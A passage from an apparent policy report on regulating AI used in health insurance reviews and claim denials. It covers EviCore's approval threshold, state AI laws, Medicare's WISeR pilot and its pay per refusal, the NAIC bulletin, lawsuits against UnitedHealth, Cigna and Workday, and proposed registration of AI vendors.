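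ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment of routine claims and that nobody was denied care, since the treatment had already taken place. Patients who get an unexpected bill might still consider that a denial of care, and may skip the test next time.

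Cigna's companies held insurance licenses and also worked as third-party administrators for employers. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system put a doctor's name on every denial, so an examiner who checked only for a signature would have found nothing wrong. The problem showed in the time doctors spent on each claim, which reporters learned from internal documents and former employees, not from a licensing file.

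### EviCore's dial

EviCore, a Cigna subsidiary, is the outside review firm for many large insurers, whose plans cover about 100 million people. In 2024 the news organizations ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that EviCore's algorithm scores each request by how likely reviewers are to approve it. Requests with high enough scores are approved immediately, and nurses and doctors review the rest. The algorithm cannot refuse a request, but EviCore can change the score needed for automatic approval, a control that some insiders called "the dial."

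Suppose Birch Review, the firm in Ellen Dunn's case, has such a dial and receives 1,000 requests. At the lower setting, the model approves 700 and sends 300 to reviewers, who refuse a quarter of them, or 75. Birch then raises the setting so that another 300 requests go to reviewers. The reviewers refuse only a tenth of these stronger requests, or 30. Birch now refuses 105 requests, 40 percent more, although its medical criteria and reviewers have not changed.

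Some of the extra refusals might be correct, since weak requests would otherwise have been approved without anyone reading them. Others might happen because a busy doctor's office didn't answer a question. Some contracts paid EviCore more if it cut health spending more, which gave it a financial reason to prefer the higher setting. ProPublica reported that EviCore told insurers they would save three dollars for each dollar they spent on its services. Cigna said that EviCore used algorithms only to speed up approvals, which is compatible with EviCore having the dial.

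Some states require utilization review firms to hold a license for this kind of work on insured plans. Yet a firm in Birch's position could file all its criteria with Maryland's insurance commissioner and the filing would not show the dial, because moving it changes no criterion. Figures on results are more useful. In Arkansas, which requires the publication of refusal rates, EviCore refused almost 20 percent of requests, compared with about 7 percent for Medicare Advantage plans nationally. The two figures cover different mixes of treatment, but a gap that large would justify asking EviCore where it had set the dial.

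### State laws on AI in treatment review

California passed the first widely copied law on the subject, SB 1120, in 2024. Texas, Maryland, Arizona and Nebraska followed in 2025, and Iowa (HF 2635) and Georgia (SB 444) in 2026. The laws in the table differ in how much they let software contribute to a refusal and in which company must comply.

| Law | Limit on software | Companies bound |
|---|---|---|
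| California SB 1120, in force January 2025 | May not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, or rely only on group data | Health plans and insurers, including those whose contractors use the software |
| Texas SB 815, September 2025 | May not make an adverse determination "wholly or partly" | Utilization review agents |
| Maryland HB 820, October 2025 | May not deny, delay or change care, or rely only on group data | Insurers, pharmacy benefit managers and review firms |
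| Nebraska LB 77, January 2026 | May not be the sole basis for a refusal | Utilization review agents |
| Arizona HB 2175, July 2026 | A doctor must review each refusal and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | Insurers |

Nebraska's limit is the easiest to satisfy. If a physician at Birch reads Cedar's score, glances at Dunn's file and signs, the score is arguably not the sole basis for the refusal. Arizona's law is stricter because it requires the physician to exercise her own judgment, but a regulator would have to prove what she was thinking. Texas's ban is the strictest on paper. A low score that steered the physician could mean that the system "partly" made the decision. Birch would answer that the score only put the requests in order. The law expressly allows software for administrative support, so much will depend on whether the insurance department thinks ordering requests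 this way qualifies.

A regulator could get some evidence from the pattern of decisions. If Birch's physicians refuse 98 percent of the requests that Cedar scores below 40 and spend less than a minute on each, their review probably adds little. Texas lets its commissioner audit a review agent's use of these systems at any time. Maryland now requires insurers to state in their quarterly reports whether software contributed to their refusals. The state has more than 100,000 refusals a year, so it could compare how often patients overturn those made with and without software, though the treatments in the two groups would differ.

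All five laws let software approve requests, which usually helps patients. This keeps dials like EviCore's legal, since they only determine which requests a person reads. The laws also cannot regulate most self-funded plans, because of ERISA, or the Medicare Advantage reviews for which insurers used nH Predict.

In states that license review firms, a legislature can add a rule on AI to the firms' existing duties, as Texas did. Its insurance department knows who the review agents are, can inspect them, and can threaten to take away their certificates. Birch has to comply whichever insurer it is working for, and the department can find out how Birch uses Cedar's model without going through Alder Health. California's law works through the insurer instead, so Alder would have to ensure that its contractors' software met the state's conditions and was open to inspection.

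Whether these rules bind Cedar depends on what counts as utilization review. Texas defines a utilization review agent as an entity that conducts reviews for an employer, a payor or a licensed administrator. Cedar sells scores to Birch, which is none of these, so Cedar probably falls outside the definition. If Cedar sold its model directly to Alder, the argument that it was conducting reviews would be stronger, especially if Alder's doctors nearly always followed the scores. Maryland defines a private review agent to include anyone who reviews on behalf of a Maryland business. If Birch were based there, the commissioner could argue that Cedar needed its own certificate.

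Cedar would reply that it only supplies a tool, as a publisher of medical guidelines does. That argument is reasonable if Birch chooses the settings and its physicians look at the records, but weaker if Cedar sets the threshold and Birch cannot explain a low score. Either way, the Texas and Nebraska laws put their duties on the review agent. A regulator who finds a fault in the model can order Birch to stop using it, but Cedar can keep selling the same model to a firm in another state.

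### Medicare hires technology companies directly

Traditional Medicare, in which the federal government pays for care itself, rarely required prior authorization. In July 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, announced a six-year trial of prior authorization in *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, began on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It targets services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as epidural steroid injections for back pain and some skin substitutes for wounds.

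CMS assigned one company to each state. Its *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet* lists Cohere Health for Texas, Genzeon for New Jersey, Humata Health for Oklahoma, Innovaccer for Ohio, Virtix Health for Washington and Zyter for Arizona. Sixty-six companies had applied, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records and indexed those released.

A doctor in one of these states can ask the company for approval before giving a listed treatment. Software may approve the request, but a clinician must review every refusal. The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes and discuss it with a clinician at the company. If she treats the patient without asking, the company reviews the bill before Medicare pays.

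Medicare's regular claims contractors, which are private insurers, still issue the payment or denial. GAO found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the contractors are bound by the technology companies' decisions, so WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to those companies. An engineer quoted in Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* claimed instead that CMS employees made the final decisions and that the technology did little. Cohere and Humata referred the publication's questions to CMS. A patient trying to find out who refused her injection would face the same difficulty, because the claims contractor, the technology company and CMS are all involved.

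CMS supervises the companies through contracts that serve many of the functions of a license. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) required applicants to have clinicians with relevant expertise, secure data systems and experience applying Medicare's coverage rules. CMS could also require companies to disclose conflicts of interest, fraud investigations, and any sanctions from licensing authorities in the previous five years. The eligibility criteria do not include a state utilization review license. CMS audits decisions and, under its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, can demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or remove a company from the program.

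### A fee for each refusal

CMS pays these companies a share of the money Medicare saves from their refusals. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the calculation for a refused prior authorization request starts with the average amount Medicare spends when a patient in that area receives the service. CMS then subtracts a discount for claims that the regular contractors would have denied anyway, estimated from the state's 2025 denial rate. The company can earn 25 percent of the rest, adjusted for the quality of its work.

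Suppose a procedure costs Medicare $1,000 on average and the contractors used to deny 10 percent of such claims. The calculation for one refusal is:

$1,000 × 0.90 × 0.25 = $225

The company earns nothing when it approves a request, and it must cover the cost of the review. It loses the $225 if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and wins approval, or if someone successfully appeals the denied claim. It also cannot earn a second payment by refusing the same request again.

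These rules make a wrong refusal unprofitable if the doctor contests it. The company keeps the fee if the doctor gives up or the patient decides to live with the pain. Low quality scores cut payments by only 5 to 10 percent, according to records described by EFF. In the example, the largest cut would reduce the company's fee per refusal from $225 to $202.50. The audits therefore matter mainly if they lead CMS to stop payments or end the contract.

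The guide also requires companies to exempt doctors who submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and get 90 percent of them approved. The exemption spares careful doctors the paperwork. But a company earns nothing from an exempt doctor's requests, so it has a small financial incentive to keep doctors near the threshold from qualifying.

The NAIC guideline forbids third-party administrators from taking a share of the savings from refusing bills after treatment, unless its exception for "managed care or related services" applies. WISeR's prior authorization work fits that exception more easily. State rules do not govern a federal program, so WISeR's companies can lawfully accept pay from Medicare that a state might forbid them to accept from an insurer.

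Other rules on treatment review are less permissive than the guideline, and the *CMS Payment Model Navigator* calls WISeR's payment arrangement a departure from laws that generally restrict payment based on coverage decisions. This arrangement is also unusual within Medicare. GAO noted that Medicare reimburses its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews. Medicare pays some auditors a share of what they recover, but only on claims it has already paid, after the patient has had the treatment.

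CMS can argue that a contractor reimbursed for its costs gains nothing from catching a useless injection, while under WISeR the government does not pay a company that finds no savings. CMS could have kept the incentive to catch useless treatment and reduced the conflict of interest by paying a fixed fee for each review and a bonus for approvals and refusals that an independent audit upheld.

### The first months of WISeR

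The program started badly. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) described letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. The letters were among more than 800 pages of records that Cohen and Guariglia announced in October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (2026).

| Company | State | CMS's complaint |
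|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent, as of late February |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of denials |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal not working a month after it was due |

*From the letters described by Hanson.*

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter said its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review. According to EFF, Innovaccer had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. CMS refused to postpone the launch. CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a corrective plan for missing its deadlines, HEALTH CARE un-covered reported in *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial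 WISeR Program*.

CMS noticed these failures within weeks and could withhold money at once, while a state insurance department would usually have to start a case against a license. CMS had designed the program, collected weekly reports on it and could name the company responsible for each state. Maryland and New York can learn much less from refusals reported by insurer. But most of the complaints concerned late letters and broken software, which are easy to see from outside, whereas judging whether the companies refused the right patients requires a medical audit.

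EFF found that one request for approval took 83 days to answer, although CMS expects a decision within 72 hours. Hanson describes a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) also reports that doctors and patients described extensive red tape.

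Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests between them in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. In Texas, Cohere Health approved about 62 percent of requests on first submission and 84 percent after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine reported that EFF's lawsuit contrasted these figures with a 92 percent approval rate in Medicare Advantage. The comparison is loose, because CMS chose WISeR's services for their history of overuse, while Medicare Advantage plans review many other services. The gap between 62 and 84 percent is more informative, because it means physician review in Texas changed the outcome for about one request in five.

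The best evidence on the program's effects comes from a *JAMA* study by researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University. The study used electronic health records to compare treatment in the six states with the rest of the country from 2024 through June 2026. Patients in the six states received epidural steroid injections 15 percent less often than expected from trends elsewhere, and the other targeted services nearly 20 percent less often, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed.

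Levin-Scherz (2026) noted in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that services outside the program did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall. He also pointed out that the six states had long had high rates of these procedures. High rates sometimes drift down on their own, but a gradual decline would not explain a sudden drop in the month the program began.

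Some of the fall probably came from doctors who stopped offering the treatments or postponed them while the portals were failing. Medicare keeps the whole saving in those cases, since the companies earn fees only on requests and bills they refuse. The study measured the use of services rather than pain or later surgery, so it could not show whether the patients who went without treatment had needed it. Measuring those outcomes will take longer than six months.

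Congress may end the WISeR trial. GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on spending federal money on the program, but the bill stalled. The stopgap law that keeps WISeR running expires on December 11, 2026.

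## 2023–2026: the firm that uses the AI is held responsible

CMS could discipline the WISeR companies because it had hired them. A state insurance department has no contract with a company like Cedar AI, and usually no license to revoke. Since 2023 most states have responded by telling insurers that they are responsible for the AI they use, whoever built it.

### The NAIC's model bulletin

The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. A bulletin explains how a commissioner interprets existing laws, so a state can issue one without a legislative vote. The model bulletin tells insurers to keep a written program for governing their AI and describes what an examiner may ask to see. ThinkAdvisor (2023) reported that insurers and technology groups had wanted a looser text and consumer groups a tighter one.

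The drafters assumed that insurers would buy much of their AI. An insurer should have controls to ensure that a vendor's system will "meet the legal standards imposed on the insurer itself" wherever it could lead to an "adverse consumer outcome". Alder Health, the insurer in Ellen Dunn's case, therefore gets no allowance for having bought its model. But *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), the version published by the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, limits "adverse consumer outcome" to decisions that harm a consumer by violating standards the department enforces, so a harsh but lawful refusal would not count.

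Alder should investigate a vendor before relying on its system. According to the law firm McDermott, it should also consider contract terms that let it audit the vendor and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. An earlier draft, quoted by Insurance Day, went further and would ideally have had insurers make vendors run governance programs as strict as the insurer's own. The final text dropped that clause and calls for audit and cooperation terms only where they are appropriate and available. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted that the final text places no direct requirements on vendors.

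These terms don't fit Alder's position well because its contract is with Birch Review. To learn anything about Cedar's model, Alder would have to make Birch demand similar rights from Cedar, and Cedar could refuse.

By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, and California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own rules or guidance, according to the NAIC (2026). Twenty-one of the adoptions came in 2024 and only four since, so the remaining 22 states may not follow soon. In spring 2025, Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* found no sign of significant enforcement in the adopting states.

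### The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement

The NAIC has also drafted a set of questionnaires for examiners, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. A draft of its fifth version appears in the papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). In Exhibit A, an insurer reports how many AI systems it uses in each part of the business, including utilization review, and how many of the models affect consumers directly. An examiner who finds little AI there can stop. Otherwise, the examiner continues to Exhibit B on governance, Exhibit C on high-risk models and Exhibit D on the data they use.

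Several of the draft's questions would apply to Dunn's case. Alder would have to describe how it tests systems that vendors supply, and how it oversees outside firms that use AI in professional work such as claims handling. If Alder did not know that Birch used Cedar's model, it would have to find out or give an incomplete answer. For systems that affect consumers directly, the draft's questions also cover whether a person is involved, whether the volume is high, how the insurer catches errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. An examiner who had asked Cigna those questions about PxDx and checked the answers against its logs might have found the 1.2-second reviews before reporters did.

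However, the insurer writes the answers, and examiners may rely on the insurer's own ratings of which models are risky. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, told the working group in August that when he asks insurers about AI governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. He mostly hears this in conversation and has seen little documentation of it. He also warned that it can be much harder for insurers to obtain rights to test a vendor's system, or to be told about important updates, than to set up their own internal controls.

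Twelve states began testing the supplement on March 2, 2026, according to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* (2026). Some added it to examinations they had already planned, and others sent it as a separate questionnaire. Florida and Louisiana took part although neither had adopted the bulletin. Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups had heavily criticized the project before it started.

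The working group planned to revise the text twice during the fall and adopt a final version at the NAIC's national meeting in November. Adoption would not require any state to use the supplement, because the exhibits are optional. The supplement also does not certify or rate an insurer's AI, as PYMNTS pointed out. It works only if a state opens an inquiry and has staff who can judge the answers.

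States can also go further on their own. Connecticut, one of the twelve, proposed in December 2026 that insurers continually test their underwriting and claims AI and have a way to halt unauthorized actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). If the proposal were adopted, Alder would need a way to stop a model that Birch operates, and few insurers could arrange that without rewriting their contracts.

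### Colorado and the European Union

An insurance commissioner can place every duty on the insurer because the insurance department already supervises the insurer. General AI laws also cover landlords, employers and lenders, many of which have no comparable supervisor. Colorado and the European Union therefore divided the duties between the firm that uses the AI (the "deployer") and the AI vendor (the "developer" in Colorado and the "provider" in the EU).

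| Law | The AI vendor must | The deployer must |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act, replaced before it took effect | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination; document the system's limits; report known discrimination risks to the attorney general | Take reasonable care; run a risk program; assess the system's impact; explain refusals and offer an appeal |
| Colorado's 2026 act, from January 2027 | Document the system's uses and limits; tell deployers about important changes | Tell people it uses the system; explain refusals; let people correct their data and ask for human review |
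| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Test, document and register the system; check it against the act's requirements; monitor it after sale | Follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversee the system; keep its logs |

Colorado's legislators postponed the 2024 act to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026. The new act drops the general duty to prevent discrimination, along with the risk programs and impact assessments. The remaining requirements are mostly disclosures. The vendor must tell the deployer how the system should and should not be used, and the deployer must tell a refused applicant what part the system played in the decision. The act also limits contract terms that would shift the cost of one party's discrimination to the other.

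Neither version of the law lets an applicant sue under it. The attorney general enforces it, so an applicant who gets a good explanation of why she was refused still has to rely on an older statute, such as the state's discrimination law, to get any money. Colorado's insurance division has separate rules on how insurers govern algorithms, which it extended in October 2025 from life insurers to auto and health insurers.

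The EU act is closer to a license, since a vendor cannot lawfully sell a high-risk system until it meets the requirements. But for most of these systems, the vendor checks its own compliance and then registers the system in a public database, so no official evaluates the system before it goes on sale. Vendors that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in May the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

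The EU's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, hiring, risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and public authorities' decisions on eligibility for health care. A private insurer's decisions on claims are not on the list. Cedar would probably have to meet the high-risk requirements if it sold its model to a public health authority to decide who qualified for rehabilitation, but probably not if it sold the same model to a private insurer for approving stays.

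A deployer can also become the provider. If Birch put its own name on Cedar's system or substantially modified it, Birch would take on Cedar's duties as provider. Cedar would still have to give Birch the information and technical access needed to comply.

### Washington's campaign against state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and telling agencies to look for federal funds they could withhold from states with burdensome ones. The order criticized Colorado's act but could not cancel it, since only Congress or a court can override a state law. Six months later states were increasingly regulating AI while Congress had stalled, according to *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026).

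The campaign did put pressure on Colorado. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against the state's 2024 act, and the legislature replaced the act within weeks. The governor and businesses had wanted a narrower law since 2024, so the suit may have hastened the change more than it caused it.

State insurance rules are better protected because, under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute does not displace state insurance law unless it specifically relates to insurance. A broad federal ban on state AI laws could therefore leave the NAIC bulletin in place, unless Congress wrote the ban to cover insurance. The supplement would be even more likely to survive, because examiners can use it under powers they have held for decades.

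### Suits against UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna

Bulletins and statutes say who should answer for a decision. Patients' lawsuits test whether anyone does.

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to his family's complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home after 19 days of physical therapy, and the family paid about $150,000 for his care until he died the next year. In November 2023 his estate and another family sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in a Minnesota federal court. They alleged that nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care, had in effect replaced doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was only a guide and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria.

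In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides state standards for these plans. He let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and a court can decide whether the company kept that promise without applying any state rule on insurers. He also let the families sue without first finishing Medicare's appeals process. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records about the tool. By then, no court had decided whether the tool made the coverage decisions or whether those decisions were wrong.

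Other patients could easily lose the protection that ruling gives them. An insurer could remove the basis for the contract claim by no longer promising that physicians will make decisions, although federal rules would still require it to consider each patient's circumstances.

Humana licensed nH Predict from naviHealth, which belongs to a competitor. JoAnne Barrows, an 86-year-old Humana member, broke her leg in 2021, and her doctor told her to put no weight on it for six weeks. Her complaint alleges that Humana stopped paying for her care after two weeks. A federal judge in Kentucky let part of her suit go ahead in 2025. Two courts are examining the same tool, each through a different insurer's contracts, and neither suit covers patients of other insurers that use it.

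The suit over PxDx, Cigna's system for rejecting bills in batches, concerns much smaller sums. Suzanne Kisting-Leung had ultrasounds because her doctor suspected ovarian cancer, and Cigna's refusals left her owing about $700. Her plan stated that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it had discretion to interpret its plans and that its process satisfied the wording. In March 2025 a federal judge in California found it plausible that a doctor who approves a batch of automated rejections has not made the decision the plan describes, and part of the case continued on that basis.

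These claims depend on whether a person made the decision, and a person can decide badly. At an August 2026 meeting recorded by the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026), Florida's insurance commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, described a health insurer that had compared its usual claims process with an almost fully automated one and found the automated one more accurate. He said most people he had discussed it with still preferred substantial human involvement. If the law made Alder liable for wrong refusals, however it reached them, Alder could use whichever process made fewer mistakes. The UnitedHealth and Cigna plaintiffs have no such rule, so they rely on promises about procedure.

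### The vendor as the employer's agent

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company that sells hiring software, instead of the employers that used it. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, had applied for more than a hundred jobs through websites that ran on Workday, and every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His suit, filed in a California federal court, alleged that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

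Workday answered that it was not Mobley's employer and that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let Mobley argue that it was the employers' agent. Federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents. Lin reasoned that a company becomes an agent when employers hand it a function they would traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She contrasted this with a spreadsheet or an email program, which does only what the employer directs. Mobley's allegation that Workday's tools recommended some candidates and screened out others was enough for the claim to proceed at that stage.

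In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over may join. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period covered. By early 2026 the court had not ruled on whether the tools discriminated, and Workday denied that they did.

The collective action puts one system's results for many employers before one court, which the nH Predict suits cannot do. Regulators also cannot see a system's results across its clients when states report refusals by insurer.

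Dunn could not simply copy Mobley's argument, which depends on statutes that include agents in the definition of an employer. But ERISA applies to companies other than the insurer if they have enough discretion over a plan to count as fiduciaries. If Birch's physicians decide whether to pay, Birch may qualify. A vendor that only supplies a score would deny having any discretion, and Dunn would have to show that the score determined the decision.

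### The score as the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question about the company that supplied the assessment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said its clients made the decisions.

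EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. These decisions need a legal basis, such as the person's explicit consent, and safeguards that include a chance to contest them. The judges held that calculating the score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. They reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the lender would have to explain a decision whose logic it did not know, while the company that knew the logic would owe no explanation.

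If Dunn lived in Germany, and Birch's physicians nearly always followed Cedar's score, she could argue that Cedar had made the decision and must explain it. In the United States, she has to work out which company in the chain a particular statute covers.

The judgment also makes a vendor's status depend on how heavily its clients rely on its score, which the vendor may not know. Cedar could protect itself by requiring every client to have a person review each result, but clients could easily agree to this and Cedar would find it hard to check whether they complied.

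### Where liability loses its force

People cannot sue over a system they do not know about. A refusal letter from Cigna did not mention PxDx, and Cigna disputed whether the system had handled some plaintiffs' bills. Job applicants could not tell which employers had switched on Workday's AI features, so in July 2025 Lin ordered Workday to produce a list of customers that had used one set of them. Europe has gone further on disclosure. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that the scoring company must explain, in terms she could understand, how it had used her data. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides what she may see.

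Vendors also limit their liability to customers. Suppose Birch pays Cedar $200,000 a year under a contract that caps Cedar's liability at one year's fees, and a fault in Cedar's model leads to refusals that cost Alder $3 million to put right. Even if Alder recovers the whole sum from Birch, Birch can collect at most $200,000 from Cedar, about 7 percent. Cedar's main reason to fix the model is then the fear of losing clients, who may never learn how often it fails. Similarly, UMR, whose process was run by people, could charge most of its settlement payments to the employers that had hired it.

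Many losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. No lawyer would take a case over Kisting-Leung's $700 bill alone, and few patients would pay to pursue one. The *Lokken* plaintiffs allege that about 0.2 percent of members appeal refusals and that they win more than 90 percent of the appeals. The 90 percent figure, like Maryland's overturn rate, is not an error rate. But if the 0.2 percent figure is even roughly right, an insurer could wrongly refuse care for years at little cost. A class action can combine such claims if a court accepts that the patients' situations are alike, but UnitedHealth can reply that patients recover at different speeds.

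Preemption removes some of the remaining claims, as it did for the *Lokken* families and does for members of employer plans. It also keeps states from effectively enforcing the NAIC bulletin over self-funded plans, so Alder would have much more freedom with those plans, even using the same reviewers and model.

Holding each insurer responsible for its own share of the errors also does not give anyone the duty to look at the total across the market. Imsirovic pointed out that many insurers may depend on the same vendor or model, so one fault can affect them all, while each sees only its own dependence.

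### What liability has achieved

The clearest results so far come from renting and lending. SafeRent Solutions sells landlords scores of prospective tenants. Mary Louis, a Massachusetts woman with a housing voucher that would pay much of her rent, was turned down for an apartment in 2021 because of her score, although she had 17 years of rental history. In 2023 a federal judge rejected SafeRent's argument that it could not be liable because landlords made the decisions. The company settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders nationwide for five years unless an independent body validated the score, even for landlords who had not been sued.

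Firms that deploy AI have also paid to settle claims over its use. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations, without admitting wrongdoing, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over allegations that it had failed to test its AI underwriting model for discrimination. The settlement also required it to set up a system for governing its models. The state relied on its existing consumer protection and lending laws rather than an AI statute.

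Both settlements rest on discrimination claims, where the law lets people challenge a system by comparing its results for different groups. A patient whose insurer refuses rehabilitation usually can't make such a comparison. In health insurance, lawsuits have mainly brought out information. More than two years after the families suing UnitedHealth filed their case, the courts gave them access to records that no state examiner had obtained through licensing.

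## 2025–2026: insurance regulators propose registering AI vendors

The families suing UnitedHealth got its records because a judge could order the company to produce them. A state insurance regulator who wants to know how a vendor's model works usually has to ask the insurer that bought it, and the vendor may refuse to cooperate. In 2025 the NAIC began designing a system that would let regulators contact vendors directly.

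### Why regulators wanted direct access

The NAIC's Third-Party Data and Models (H) Task Force had the job of proposing how states should oversee the data and predictive models that insurers get from other companies. A working group led by Jason Lapham of Colorado and Nicole Crockett of Florida took over that job.

In August 2025, Lapham said regulators rarely had trouble getting information about a model from an insurer but often had trouble getting it from a vendor, according to minutes in the NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2025). He said Colorado had asked a large vendor, which he did not name, for the information regulators customarily request, and the vendor did not supply it. The state then drafted a bulletin telling insurers they could no longer use that vendor. The information arrived soon afterward, and Colorado dropped the bulletin.

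Colorado got what it wanted by threatening the vendor's customers, over whom it already had authority. This suggests that a state can sometimes manage without licensing vendors. But a department must first know which vendor to ask about, and it has to repeat the process with each one that refuses.

Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada's insurance department gave another example, in which a vendor supplied insurers with drivers' traffic violations from several states. States differ on which violations an insurer may count against a driver, and the vendor had not accounted for those differences. Insurers used the data without understanding which violations they could charge for under Nevada law.

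Both officials focused mainly on property and casualty insurance, such as car and home policies. Insurers file rates for these policies with the state, so regulators often see the vendor's model, or at least learn that it exists. In Nevada, vendors can file rating and underwriting models through SERFF, the electronic system that states use for rate filings, but not models used only to handle claims or detect fraud. A regulator is therefore more likely to have seen the model that priced Ellen Dunn's car insurance than the one that scored her request for rehabilitation.

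### Registration or licensure

On October 29, 2025, Lapham asked the group whether vendors should register or obtain a license. He wondered whether registration would give regulators the authority to get information on time, and whether a license would demand more than the group needed. As a possible compromise, he mentioned a license that would authorize vendors to serve insurers without imposing the requirements that apply to insurers.

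The group's aims were narrower than those of the TPA laws. It mainly wanted access to models and data, and then to check how vendors governed them. Lapham said a vendor's finances might be outside the scope at this stage. That is reasonable for a company like Cedar AI, which holds no premiums and pays no claims. The financial tests in the TPA laws would not measure whether its model scores patients correctly.

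Some states already had an informal system. Christian Citarella of New Hampshire said his state had no law suited to companies that sell scores to insurers, so it let them file their models through SERFF, and insurers could refer to those filings. Vendors seemed to value the approval. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, pointed out that it is not easy to judge from a rate filing how a vendor governs its models. Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania worried that regulators would not have time to review the models if every vendor filed them.

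Officials from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont drafted the framework. They chose registration because, as Lapham later explained, it would give regulators the information they needed without requiring a vendor to get a license in each state.

### The December draft

The NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors*, dated December 9, 2025, covered all kinds of insurance. It proposed requiring vendors to register before insurers could use their models or data for functions that directly affect consumers, such as pricing, underwriting, claims, utilization review, marketing or fraud detection.

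If Cedar wanted to sell its model directly to Alder Health, Dunn's insurer, for deciding claims, Cedar would tell the state who owned and ran the company and where insurers were using its models. It would describe how it developed, tested and monitored the models, controlled changes to them, and reported and fixed defects. It would also agree to give regulators documents on request, including test results, any checks for bias, and change logs.

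Cedar would start as "applied" and become "applied with governance approval" once a regulator had approved its governance program. The drafters left a blank for who would give this approval, and suggested a single state, a lead regulator or a committee. Cedar would become "registered" when the state accepted its application. Lapham said insurers could use a vendor's models from that point.

Every year a senior officer of Cedar would have to attest that its governance program was effective, applied to all the relevant models and complied with the state's insurance laws. Cedar would also have to report material changes to its model.

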